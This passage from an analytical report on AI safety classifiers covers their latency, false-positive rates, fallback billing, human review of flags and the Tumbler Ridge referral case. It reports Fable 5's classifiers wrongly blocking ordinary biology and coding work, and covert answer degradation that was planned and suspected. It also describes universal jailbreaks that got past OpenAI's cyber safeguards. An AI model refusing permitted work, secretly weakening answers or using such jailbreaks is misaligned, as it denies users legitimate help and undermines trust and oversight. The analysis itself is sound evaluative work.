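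Batching can also make a published time misleading. GuardReasoner generated 285 tokens in 792 milliseconds, or 2.8 milliseconds per token. To produce each token, a GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory, which takes an A100 about 8 milliseconds for 8 billion parameters at the usual precision (about 16 gigabytes). The study may therefore have divided the time for a batch of eight by eight, although a newer GPU or several working together could also explain the speed. If it did divide the time this way, a user would wait for the whole batch, about 6.3 seconds for GuardReasoner and 0.45 seconds for RealGuard, though the ratio between them would stay the same.

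A typical time can leave out long delays, as the embedding filter shows. Its component times add up to 38 milliseconds, but the median measured from end to end was 41, the mean 53 and the 99th percentile 326. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the extra time to overheads such as data conversion, irregular GPU scheduling and the software's memory clean-up. They timed only 100 prompts after a warm-up, so the 99th percentile depends on one or two slow requests. Their headline figure of 37.6 milliseconds is also a sum of component times, for a version of the filter that averaged 55 milliseconds from end to end.

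None of these tests reproduces a busy service, where requests have to queue. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time is

time for one check / (1 − share of capacity in use)

A 57-millisecond check would take 114 milliseconds on average on a server running at 50% of capacity, and 570 milliseconds at 90%. Real GPU servers process requests in batches, so the exact numbers would differ, but waits still grow sharply as a server approaches its limit. A provider can keep waits short by leaving some hardware idle, but it then needs more hardware to handle the same traffic.

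Real prompts can also be much longer than test prompts. The average input in Sharma and colleagues' sample from Claude.ai was 19,323 tokens, while GuardChain's language model was trained on inputs of at most 512 tokens. Covering the average input would take 38 passes, or 0.9 seconds if they ran one after another at 24 milliseconds each. Reading only the first 512 tokens would be faster, but an attacker could put the harmful request after them.

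A check on another company's server adds network delay, which Ahmed and colleagues put at 100 to 300 milliseconds for cloud moderation services. Even a probe on the same machine as the model can slow down under load. Llorente-Saguer's probe took 4 milliseconds when run alone, while the probe on Beam delayed the median first token by 97 milliseconds with 64 simultaneous users. The models and software were very different, so load explains only part of the difference.

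### Delay and lost work in agent tasks

An agent calls a model repeatedly, using the result of one step to choose the next. Suppose a task takes 200 calls of 15 seconds each, including the time to run tools, for a total of 50 minutes. Taking the published times at face value, a check on every call would add:

| Delay per call | Added to the task | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 4 ms, as for the probe | 0.8 seconds | 0.03% |
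| 57 ms, as for RealGuard | 11 seconds | 0.4% |
| 792 ms, as for GuardReasoner | 2 minutes 38 seconds | 5% |
| 5 seconds, an assumed account-level check | 16 minutes 40 seconds | 33% |

A chat user might tolerate an occasional five-second wait, but the same wait on every call would make the agent's task a third longer. The total delay depends on the mean delay per call, so the median can be misleading here too. The embedding filter's mean delay is 53 milliseconds, 30% higher than its median.

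Streaming doesn't help agents much, because they usually need a complete command before they can act. Checking the whole response before releasing it therefore adds relatively little delay. Checking afterwards is riskier than in a chat, because the agent may have deleted a file or broken into another computer before the response is flagged.

Wrong stops can cost more time than the checks themselves. At a false positive rate of 0.05% per call, a 200-call task has a 9.5% chance of an interruption. If the agent has to start again each time, the expected number of calls needed to finish is

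((1 − f)^(−n) − 1) / f

where f is the false positive rate and n is the number of calls in the task. Here that gives about 210 calls. The extra 10 take about 2.6 minutes on average, almost exactly as long as adding 792 milliseconds to every call. Most tasks lose nothing, while an interrupted one loses about 25 minutes.

A slower check can therefore save time if it makes fewer mistakes. For example, one check takes 57 milliseconds and wrongly stops 0.05% of calls, while a hypothetical second check takes 792 milliseconds and wrongly stops a tenth as many. Over 200 calls, each adds just under three minutes on average, counting both delays and lost work. Over 1,000 calls, the faster check adds about 76 minutes and the slower one about 20. Using the slower check only to review calls the faster one flags would add less time than using either alone, provided that it corrected most of the false alarms.

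The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that a restart can succeed, but the same file or phrase may trigger the same block again. An agent would lose less if it saved its progress, or if it could wait for a review and then continue.

Checking every call also means that attackers have to pass more checks. OpenAI estimates that meaningful help with cyberattacks takes dozens to hundreds of turns. If each disguised request independently had a 95% chance of passing, 100 in a row would all pass only 0.6% of the time. A universal jailbreak avoids this problem because it works on every call.

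OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak from its automated search and tested it on cybersecurity tasks involving hundreds of tool calls. The model completed 83.0% of the tasks with blocking off and 10.0% with blocking on. It completed none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards against that attack. The UK AI Security Institute, which had detailed access to the safeguards, still found universal jailbreaks in every round of its own testing. Some allowed long agent tasks, and many took only hours to develop.

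## What a wrongly blocked request costs, and who pays

A false alarm that interrupts a 50-minute agent task wastes about 25 minutes on average, while a chat user may only need to rephrase a question. How much users lose overall depends on how often false alarms happen, which is hard to establish. Published block rates for Claude Fable 5 alone range from under 5% to nearly 100%, because the people who measured them counted different things.

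### Four ways to count

Providers most often publish the share of live traffic that their safeguards flag, such as the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This rate reflects what people really ask, but it counts correct flags as well as mistaken ones and gives little weight to small groups such as biologists.

A classifier's flag rate is higher per session than per exchange, because one flag is enough for the whole session to count. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. If sessions averaged ten exchanges, 5% of sessions could mean anywhere from 0.5% of exchanges, with one flag in each affected session, to 5%, with every exchange in those sessions flagged. By the same arithmetic, Sonnet 4.5's rate of 0.05% of exchanges would be at most 0.5% of sessions. Fable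 5's safeguards therefore seem to have triggered much more often, though they also covered cybersecurity.

Outside testers can't see live traffic, so they send prompts they know are harmless. Every flag is then a mistake, but the false positive rate they measure depends heavily on which prompts they choose.

Complaints are the weakest basis for estimating a false positive rate, since nobody knows how many harmless requests went through. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* (2026) puts the number of Claude users at 18 to 30 million, so even if only 1% of them were wrongly blocked, at least 180,000 people would have reason to complain. However, complaints can reveal failures that a test set would miss. Mike Famulare, a disease modeller at the Gates Foundation, reported that Fable 5's classifier fired at the start of nearly every session on his account, including one in which he had typed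 only "hello!"

Famulare found no files or tool results in the conversation that could explain this. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including its memory of earlier conversations, so text the user didn't type can cause a block. The bug report doesn't establish whether that happened here.

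### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Llorente-Saguer's comparison of safety classifiers shows how much the choice of harmless prompts matters. For each classifier, he found the threshold that would flag 1% of a harmless set and measured recall at that threshold. He did this with 500 ordinary instructions from a dataset called Alpaca, and again with 250 prompts from XSTest, which look harmful on the surface. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program would be a prompt of this kind. The ranges below cover three collections of harmful prompts:

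| Classifier | Recall with ordinary harmless prompts | Recall with harmless prompts that look harmful |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 99.7–100% | 97.5–99.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 94.4–98.5% | 86.9–92.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 80.0–95.4% | 14.5–30.5% |
| Llorente-Saguer's probe, average of 12 small models | 59.6–86.7% | 76.9–94.1% |

The harmful prompts and their scores were the same in both columns. ShieldGemma gave some XSTest prompts very high scores, so keeping false positives at 1% meant raising the threshold above the scores of most harmful prompts as well. The probe's recall went up on XSTest, so a set of prompts that is hard for one classifier can be easy for another.

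One percent of 250 prompts is two or three, so only a few prompts determined each threshold in the right-hand column. ShieldGemma's drop is still too large to dismiss. Its chance of scoring a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, which is measured using all the prompts, also fell from about 99% to between 76% and 86%.

A provider that set ShieldGemma's threshold on ordinary prompts would keep the high recall but get more false positives. It could truthfully report a false positive rate of 1%, even though the rate would be much higher for users whose harmless questions sound dangerous.

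### Fable 5's launch

The safeguards on Fable 5 covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and some AI development. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* collects the block rates that independent evaluators reported. Together with Anthropic's own figure, and a small self-published test called *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, they give very different impressions of the same model:

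| Source of the figure | What it counts | Share blocked or sent to another model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | User sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in a general index of ten tests | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Self-published test | Exam questions in eight subjects | 36% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

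These figures can all be right. If one session in 20 touched on a restricted subject, a classifier that blocked all of those sessions and nothing else would fire in 5% of sessions.

An average score can hide how much blocking affects particular subjects. Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways, once with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answering the blocked questions, and once with every block counted as a failure. The overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. If both scores came from the same run, the safeguards must have blocked at least 37.6% of the GPQA Diamond questions.

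The self-published test used questions from MMLU, the general exam benchmark. Its author took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects and sent them one at a time through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, asking only for the letter of the right answer. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fable 5's classifier blocked 43:

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
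| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and another about how infrared light helps chemists identify molecules.

The 36% total means little outside this test, because half of the eight subjects were in biology, chemistry or medicine. The sample is also small, at 15 questions per subject. If the true block rate for school biology were 82%, all 15 questions would still be blocked 5% of the time. The author emphasizes that school biology had a higher block rate than virology, but a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the classifier treated the two subjects alike. The test also covered only one configuration of a classifier that Anthropic has since retrained.

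The broad pattern is better supported than any of these rates. All 43 blocks fell in four related subjects, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. This makes it harder to say what counts as a false positive. A classifier designed to block all biology worked as intended when it blocked the giraffe question, but the student who asked it still didn't get an answer.

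In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on narrower rules and reported about 85% fewer biology blocks in its testing. If the new version still stopped everything the company wanted to stop, about 85% of the biology blocks at launch were unnecessary by its later standard. Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork became much less likely to trigger the classifier. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, so the remaining blocks mainly affect professional biologists.

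### Scientists and security researchers

Some people lost access to Fable 5 for work that only resembled biology. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes trying to use it to rewrite salmon, a widely used program for analysing gene activity, in another programming language. He had done similar conversions of his laboratory's software with earlier Claude models. He wrote a detailed plan with instructions for testing, but Fable's classifier immediately rejected the request and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. The task was to translate existing code, but the plan presumably contained a lot of genetics vocabulary.

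In cybersecurity, the exam test found no blocks, whereas Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly everything. This is most likely because the classifier reacts to practical tasks, such as finding or exploiting a flaw, and lets textbook questions through. Anthropic says that Fable models can help with routine security work but that users "should expect high fallback rates". A security researcher could therefore be blocked much more often than the exam test suggests.

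### What a fallback gives the user

A fallback sends a blocked request to a less capable model instead of returning nothing. By default, Anthropic's apps rerun the request on a Claude Opus model in the same conversation, show a notice and label the answer with that model's name. As of late 2026, Opus 5 answers blocked requests about biology, chemistry and AI development, and Opus 4.8 answers those about offensive cybersecurity. Requests that try to extract the model's private reasoning get no fallback. Opus has its own safeguards, so it may block the request too.

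Businesses that use the API have to turn on fallback to another model. Otherwise, a flagged request comes back blocked. They can let Anthropic choose the fallback model or name up to three themselves. If an agent delegates work to other agents, each of their requests needs its own fallback setting. The fallback can fail if the second model is overloaded or the customer has reached its limit for that model.

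If the classifier stops a streamed answer partway through, the second model continues from the text already written. It normally can't use Fable's earlier reasoning, so it has to work out the rest of the answer itself. If the classifier blocks the request before any output, the wait for the first text includes the time spent on the failed attempt.

When safeguards divert a request to another model, the main loss is the difference in ability between the two models. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% when safeguards diverted a task to Opus 4.8. This comparison is rough because the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others. The published overall pass rate of 22.0% would imply that about 15% of tasks were diverted, but the reported share is 35%. The evaluators may have counted partly diverted tasks differently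 for the two figures.

In the apps, the conversation stays on Opus after a block until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another block, because the original request is still in the conversation. Someone who asks one question about toxicology may therefore get weaker help with a spreadsheet later in the same conversation.

Even so, a weaker answer is usually much better than none, so a fallback lowers the cost of a false alarm and justifies blocking at a lower chance of harm. If it cut that cost from $10 to $1 in the earlier biology example, the blocking threshold would drop from about one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. A malicious user also gets the weaker model's answer, so the cost of a miss should include only the extra harm that Fable's answer could do.

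Fallback can make each mistake less harmful to users and still leave them worse off overall. If each false alarm does a tenth as much harm but the provider responds by blocking 20 times as many harmless requests, the total harm to users doubles.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* shows that the company has kept this arrangement for its current model and has verification programmes for professionals whose work is affected.

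### Switches that users couldn't see

A fallback harms users more when nobody tells them about it. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) described the new GPT-5.3-Codex as the company's most capable model for cybersecurity and announced an access programme for defenders. OpenAI's safeguards then began sending some users' requests to an older model.

A programmer who posted in *Ask HN* (2026), on the technology forum Hacker News, noticed on February 12 that Codex had become slower and felt different. The programmer turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 had answered. They were later rerouted again, even after verifying their identity with OpenAI. A message quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* confirms that OpenAI was rerouting users because of its cybersecurity checks and planned to add notifications to Codex.

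A bug also caused OpenAI's system to mistakenly flag some users for cyber abuse. OpenAI appears to have fixed it, but anyone affected before then could have spent hours looking for the fault in their own code or prompts. With a visible notice, they would have known to wait, verify their identity or use another tool.

OpenAI's API handles suspected cyber misuse more openly, by returning an error message, but repeated flags can lead to a loss of access that may last for days. OpenAI tells customers who need access back before a seven-day period ends to contact support. A mistaken suspension of that length would harm a company that has built a product on the model far more than a few weak answers would.

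Anthropic planned a different kind of hidden restriction for Fable 5. According to Fortune (2026), the model would still answer requests that appeared to involve building advanced AI models, but Anthropic would limit how useful its answers were without telling the user. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

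A low false positive rate doesn't reassure users much if they can't tell which answers were deliberately weakened. A researcher whose request is wrongly flagged may build on the weakened answer, or conclude from it that a promising idea doesn't work. Outsiders also can't measure the false positive rate, because a weakened answer looks like an ordinary poor one. Anthropic's current help page describes visible fallbacks for this category, which remove both problems.

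Some users have remained suspicious since the policy ended. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) reports a complaint in November from the developer Pietro Schirano, who believed that Claude was sabotaging his machine learning research. He had built a tool to send such work to two other models, Astra and Neon. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research when serving them, but that it had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills during training. If that is right, Schirano had run into a weakness of the model itself, and Anthropic lost some of his business without any block that a classifier log would record.

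### Who is billed for a block

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic charged nothing for a request that its classifiers blocked before the model had written any output, as Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain. By September 2026, the company had started charging for some of these blocks:

| Reason for the block | Charged if blocked before any output |
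|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | No |
| Biology | Yes |
| Development of competing AI models | Yes |
| Extraction of the model's reasoning | Yes |
| Other harms, or no category given | No |

Anthropic says it charges for blocked requests to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It charges only in categories where it measures few false positives, and it may change those categories as its measurements change.

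If a safeguard blocks an answer partway through, the customer pays in every category for the input and any output that has already arrived. If a second model then answers, the customer pays for that too, at the second model's prices.

Switching from Fable to Opus would be particularly expensive in long conversations without a credit from Anthropic. Models normally process the entire conversation again at every turn, so providers cache the results for the earlier part. On Claude, reading from the cache costs 10% of the usual input price, while writing to it costs 125% if the cache lasts five minutes or 200% if it lasts an hour. Each model needs its own cache, so the user would have to pay to write the whole conversation again after the switch. Anthropic's credit reduces this to the price of reading it.

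The credit is automatic when Anthropic's servers handle the fallback. Developers who write their own retry have to claim it, and under the launch rules they had to do so within five minutes and without changing the conversation. There is no credit for blocks by the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 or for batch requests.

Anthropic's servers also store which model took over a conversation for about an hour. During that time, later requests in the conversation that allow fallback go straight to the second model. This saves the customer from paying for repeated blocked attempts, but Fable doesn't answer later questions that would not have been blocked.

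### The bill for one long request

Suppose a customer sends a 200,000-token request and expects a 2,000-token answer. For round numbers, assume that input costs $10 per million tokens on Fable and $5 on Opus, and that output costs five times as much on each. In the first column, the request continues a conversation already in Fable's cache. In the second, it contains a new document and doesn't use the cache.

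| What happens | Ongoing conversation | New document |
|---|---|---|
| Fable answers normally | $0.30 | $2.10 |
| Cybersecurity block, then Opus answers | $0.15 | $1.05 |
| Biology block, no fallback | $0.20 | $2.00 |
| Biology block, then Opus answers | $0.35 | $3.05 |
| Block halfway through the answer, then Opus finishes it | $0.38 | $3.08 |

A wrongly blocked security researcher gets a weaker answer at half the normal price. A biologist also gets a weaker answer, but pays 17% more than Fable's answer would have cost in the ongoing conversation and 45% more with the new document. A biologist with no fallback pays $2.00 for the new document and gets no answer.

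In the ongoing conversation, the biologist's total would be $1.50 without the credit, because storing the conversation in Opus's five-minute cache would cost $1.25, instead of $0.10 to read it. Remembering the block saves a further $0.20 on each later turn that Fable's classifier would have stopped.

For a person working at a screen, lost time usually matters more than any of these charges. Five minutes spent rephrasing a question costs $5 at a wage of $60 an hour. The charges matter more for automated software, which can send thousands of blocked requests before anyone notices.

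### Deterring attackers at customers' expense

It is reasonable for providers to charge for blocked requests. If blocked requests are free, an attacker pays only for those that succeed and can keep rewording a request until one gets through, limited only by the number of requests the account may send. Each block also shows the attacker that a particular wording doesn't work.

However, the charge is small for anyone sending short prompts. At the assumed prices, a blocked request of 1,000 tokens costs one cent. Anthropic's paid testers made about 198,000 attempts against its production classifiers. If every attempt had been that short and blocked before any output, the total would have been about $2,000, compared with the $15,000 that a participant in the company's earlier testing programme could win. That amount would be unlikely to deter a group trying to build a biological weapon.

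The same charge weighs more heavily on people with long documents. A biologist whose 200,000-token request is blocked once pays as much as an attacker who sends 200 short probes. The charge would be a bigger obstacle to some jailbreaks, which need long prompts to hide the harmful request among harmless material.

The deterrent makes most sense against companies that try to copy a model by collecting its reasoning on a huge scale. Ten million blocked requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost such a company $100,000. But legitimate software can trigger this classifier too. Developers often ask a model to write its reasoning in a separate field of the answer, and Anthropic lists this as a common cause of blocks. Until someone corrected the prompt, an application that made 10,000 such requests a day would incur charges of $100 a day, and no fallback model would answer them.

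The case for charging biologists for blocked requests depends on what Anthropic means by few false positives. Its developer guide refers to low "volumes" of them, which could still mean a high rate among the few people who work in the field. Its help page says that the rates are lowest in these categories. Anthropic publishes no numbers for either.

Anthropic may also count false positives differently from its customers. Its biology classifier is meant to catch dual-use requests, including virology and drug design, so Anthropic would count a flag on a vaccine researcher's harmless question about a virus as correct. The company advises against using Fable models for professional biology research, so these customers have some warning, but those who try anyway bear the consequences of the block.

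Anthropic could spare most wrongly blocked users the charge by waiving it for an account's first few blocks each month, or by refunding blocks it later accepts were mistaken. Someone sending thousands of probes from one account would still pay for nearly all of them. Attackers could spread their requests over many accounts to get more free blocks, so the allowance would have to be small.

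## Human review of flagged conversations

Before Anthropic could refund a mistaken block, someone would have to decide that it was a mistake. Software can settle many cases, but providers still use people for the most difficult and serious ones. Reviewers label the examples used to test classifiers, check images that may show child abuse, judge appeals, investigate accounts, and decide whom to ban or report to the police. Their time is expensive, and users lose some privacy whenever a reviewer reads their conversations, even if no action follows.

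### Where people come in

To measure a classifier's mistakes, a provider needs test examples labelled with the right answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage cybersecurity monitor. OpenAI tested the first stage, which only recognises the topic, against machine-made labels. For the second stage, cybersecurity experts labelled every test example by hand, including borderline cases and jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version.

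Finding new examples of this kind takes even longer. In one exercise, testers spent 2,151 hours looking for harmful content that the second stage let through. They submitted 279 reports, and OpenAI counted a report only if two expert labellers agreed with it. This left 132 confirmed misses, which took an average of about 16 hours of testing each, not counting the labellers' time.

Moderators also check images. In its EU transparency report for 2024, OpenAI says that when a classifier flags an upload as possible child sexual abuse material, the system temporarily removes it and a moderator decides whether it is illegal. OpenAI reports illegal material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US organisation that passes reports to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 of these reports for the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. At two minutes each,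 three people could check a day's reports. The real workload may be larger, because moderators also see harmless images that the classifiers flagged by mistake, or smaller, because OpenAI sometimes sends several reports about the same user or image.

For most other violations, OpenAI's software tracks each account's record and sends warnings. Manual review typically identifies the individual violations that can lead to a ban, according to the 2024 report, and a person reads any appeal.

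Users can also report harmful answers, but they may not hear back. In *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, describes sending OpenAI 20 reports from a 13-year-old's account in September 2025. OpenAI replied once in two weeks and didn't say which report it was answering. The group couldn't tell whether anyone had read the other 19.

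### From a flag to a person

OpenAI describes slightly different review processes for violence and for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which covers violence, OpenAI says it uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools to look for signs of a threat. Trained staff then review the flagged conversation, the surrounding messages and the account's earlier behavior. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on.

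Staff investigate a small share of cases in more detail, using structured criteria to assess the risk. Mental health and behavioral experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police if it concludes that the risk of harm to others is imminent and credible.

In cybersecurity and biology, automated systems review accounts first, as described earlier, and only certain high-risk cases go to a person. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's description of these reviews gives the number of flags that reach a person.

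Referral to law enforcement is the last step of the process. OpenAI reported making more than 200 referrals over possible violence in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That is about two a day, compared with 700 child safety reports. A moderator can usually judge an illegal image from the image itself, whereas a reviewer assessing possible violence has to predict what someone will do.

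### The price of reading every flag

The example service with a billion exchanges a day produced about 500,000 flags, of which 950 were correct. If a person spent two minutes on each flag, the work would take about 16,700 hours a day, or nearly 2,100 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. At $30 an hour, it would cost $500,000 a day, or about $183 million a year. If each reviewer worked 220 days a year, the provider would have to employ about 3,500 people to cover every day.

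Few social media companies face a similar volume. TikTok had 169 million users in the EU and removed about 27.8 million pieces of content in the first half of 2025, roughly 154,000 a day (TikTok, 2025). The example service would have more than three times as many flags to review each day, and nearly all of them would be false positives.

At $1 per flag, finding each harmful exchange costs $527 if reviewers recognise every one, which they probably wouldn't. Someone who reads 240 flags a day would see a harmful exchange about once every two working days. Axelsson's warning about operators who stop trusting their alarms applies to these reviewers, since 99.8% of what they read is harmless.

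Two minutes is also optimistic. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer could read about 500 words, slightly more than the average answer in Sharma and colleagues' sample from Claude.ai. The average input in that sample was about 14,500 words and would take nearly an hour. These are the costs under different assumptions:

| Flags per day | Minutes per flag | Cost per hour | Reviewers on duty | Cost per year |
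|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 2 | $30 | 2,083 | $183 million |
| 50,000 | 2 | $30 | 208 | $18 million |
| 500,000 | 5 | $20 | 5,208 | $304 million |
| 500,000 | 60 | $30 | 62,500 | $5.5 billion |
| 500,000 | 20 | $100 | 20,833 | $6.1 billion |

The second row assumes a flag rate of 0.005%, a tenth of the original. The third shows that cheaper reviewers don't save money if they take much longer. None of the rows includes the cost of managers, training or offices.

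The last row is the most realistic for the biology example, where every flag comes from a biology question. A general moderator can recognise a death threat but probably can't tell whether advice on growing a virus would help a vaccine researcher or someone building a weapon. A specialist with the right training might cost $100 an hour and need 20 minutes to work through the science in each case. If the provider wanted two specialists to agree on each case, as OpenAI did for its testers' reports, the cost would double.

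Even so, hiring enough reviewers may be a bigger obstacle than paying them. A flag is worth reviewing if the chance that it is correct, multiplied by the damage a reviewer could still prevent, exceeds the cost of the review. If one flag in 527 is correct and each review costs $33, reviewers must be able to prevent an average of at least $17,600 in damage per harmful exchange. The earlier example put the cost of a miss at $100,000, so specialist review would be worthwhile if it prevented about a fifth of that. But the provider would need more than 20,000 biologists on duty every day, and it would have trouble hiring them at any plausible wage.

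Better figures for these calculations are hard to find. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to report how many moderators they employ and which languages those moderators cover. OpenAI acknowledges a duty to report on its human moderation in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, but neither the letter nor the company's written report for 2024 gives a headcount. None of the OpenAI documents discussed here gives reviewers' pay or the time they spend on a case, so the minutes and wages in the table are assumptions.

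### Automated review of flags

A provider can save specialists' time by having a capable model read the flags first. If this model dismissed 99% of the false flags and kept 90% of the correct ones, 5,855 of the 500,950 daily flags would remain, and 855 of those would be correct. Precision would rise from 0.2% to about 15%.

The model's reading has a cost too. At the $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens assumed earlier for Opus, reading 20,000 tokens and writing 500 costs about 11 cents. The provider's own computing cost would probably be lower than this customer price. The table compares the two approaches:

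| | General reviewers read every flag | A model reads first, then specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that people read each day | 500,950 | 5,855 |
| Time and cost per human review | 2 minutes, $1 | 20 minutes, $33 |
| Reviewers on duty | 2,087 | 244 |
| Total cost per year | $183 million | $92 million |
| Correct flags dismissed by the model each day | None | 95 |
| Cost per harmful exchange found | $527 | $294 |

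Specialists who take ten times as long per case would cost half as much overall. The model would account for about $21 million of the $92 million.

The 99% and 90% are assumptions, and they may be too generous. If a reasoning classifier had already raised the flags, a similar model would tend to repeat its mistakes and dismiss fewer of them. Published results for such models are also mixed. On the expert-labelled test set, the reasoning monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex had these results:

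| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Users' requests | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

By the experts' standard, about three in four of the answers the monitor flagged should have passed. It also let through more than a fifth of the requests it should have caught. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to get higher recall. It had also filled the test with difficult cases, so neither rate shows how the monitor performs on ordinary traffic. The company doesn't report how often its experts agreed with one another, so it's hard to tell how many of these mistakes another expert would also have made.

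A provider may not notice harmful conversations that the automated reviewer wrongly dismisses. OpenAI has human raters check samples of its classifiers' output, which works well for common errors. In the example, though, only about one dismissed flag in 5,200 is harmful, so having specialists read a random sample would cost about $174,000 per miss found. Reading the highest-scoring dismissed flags first would cost less per miss, but wouldn't give a reliable estimate of the total number of misses.

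Automation makes most sense for penalties that a provider can easily undo. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat by itself if the user seemed fixated on violence. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company may temporarily pause the account if this happens several times. A novelist who loses a chat this way can start another, but a mistaken report to the police is much harder to take back.

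### The account in the Tumbler Ridge case

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at the local secondary school before taking her own life, DW reports. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

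O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26. An automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to determine whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to law enforcement. OpenAI concluded that she had broken them and closed the account, but did not refer her because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

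ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the suspect's conversations described violent scenarios and that employees discussed alerting the authorities. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's summary of the Journal's reporting, states that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

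In a lawsuit filed in California in September 2026, British Columbia makes the stronger claim that OpenAI's review team recommended a referral and the company's leaders rejected the recommendation (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). If that is true, the reviewers were right and the failure came after their review. If the staff were merely divided, their criteria matter more. No court has tested the allegation. The public can't judge how alarming the conversations were because nobody has released them, and OpenAI has refused to give them to the province.

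OpenAI's threshold for referral in June 2025 was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The company has kept nearly the same wording but changed what reviewers need to see. Under the newer criteria, a case can qualify even if the user never mentions a target, a method or a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under these criteria.

According to the letter, OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on the criteria "several months" earlier, so at least some of the changes probably came before the shooting. O'Leary doesn't mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. Such a review could have brought this case up again, and it would have taken fairly little work because the company had already identified the accounts and people had already read the conversations.

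The ban did little because the user opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed. The company found that account only after her name became public, and then passed it to the police. Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) confirms that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the attack. A ban can stop someone from getting further help from the model, but if the person returns unnoticed, reviewers can no longer monitor a user they already had reason to watch.

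OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds that OpenAI's automated systems use to detect violence.

### How ready a provider should be to call the police

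Outsiders can't tell how many other people OpenAI would have referred to the police in June 2025 under a looser threshold. OpenAI hasn't said how many accounts with similar conversations it reviewed or how many of those users went on to hurt anyone. Referring every user with similar conversations would have been an easy decision if there were ten of them, but the police could hardly have investigated 50,000.

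The rule from the earlier biology example also applies here. If failing to report a future attacker is 2,000 times as bad as reporting a harmless person, the provider should make a referral when the chance of an attack is above about one in 2,000. This assumes that the police would always prevent the attack. If they could prevent only one in ten, the threshold would rise to about one in 200. British Columbia argues in its lawsuit that one phone call could have prevented the shooting, but that depends on what the police would have found and what they could legally have done.

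Under either assumption, the provider should report people who will probably never attack anyone. That conflicts with the ordinary meaning of "imminent and credible", which suggests a much higher probability. A provider might still prefer the stricter standard, because a mistaken referral can lead to an arrest, and 2,000 may be too high a ratio once that is counted.

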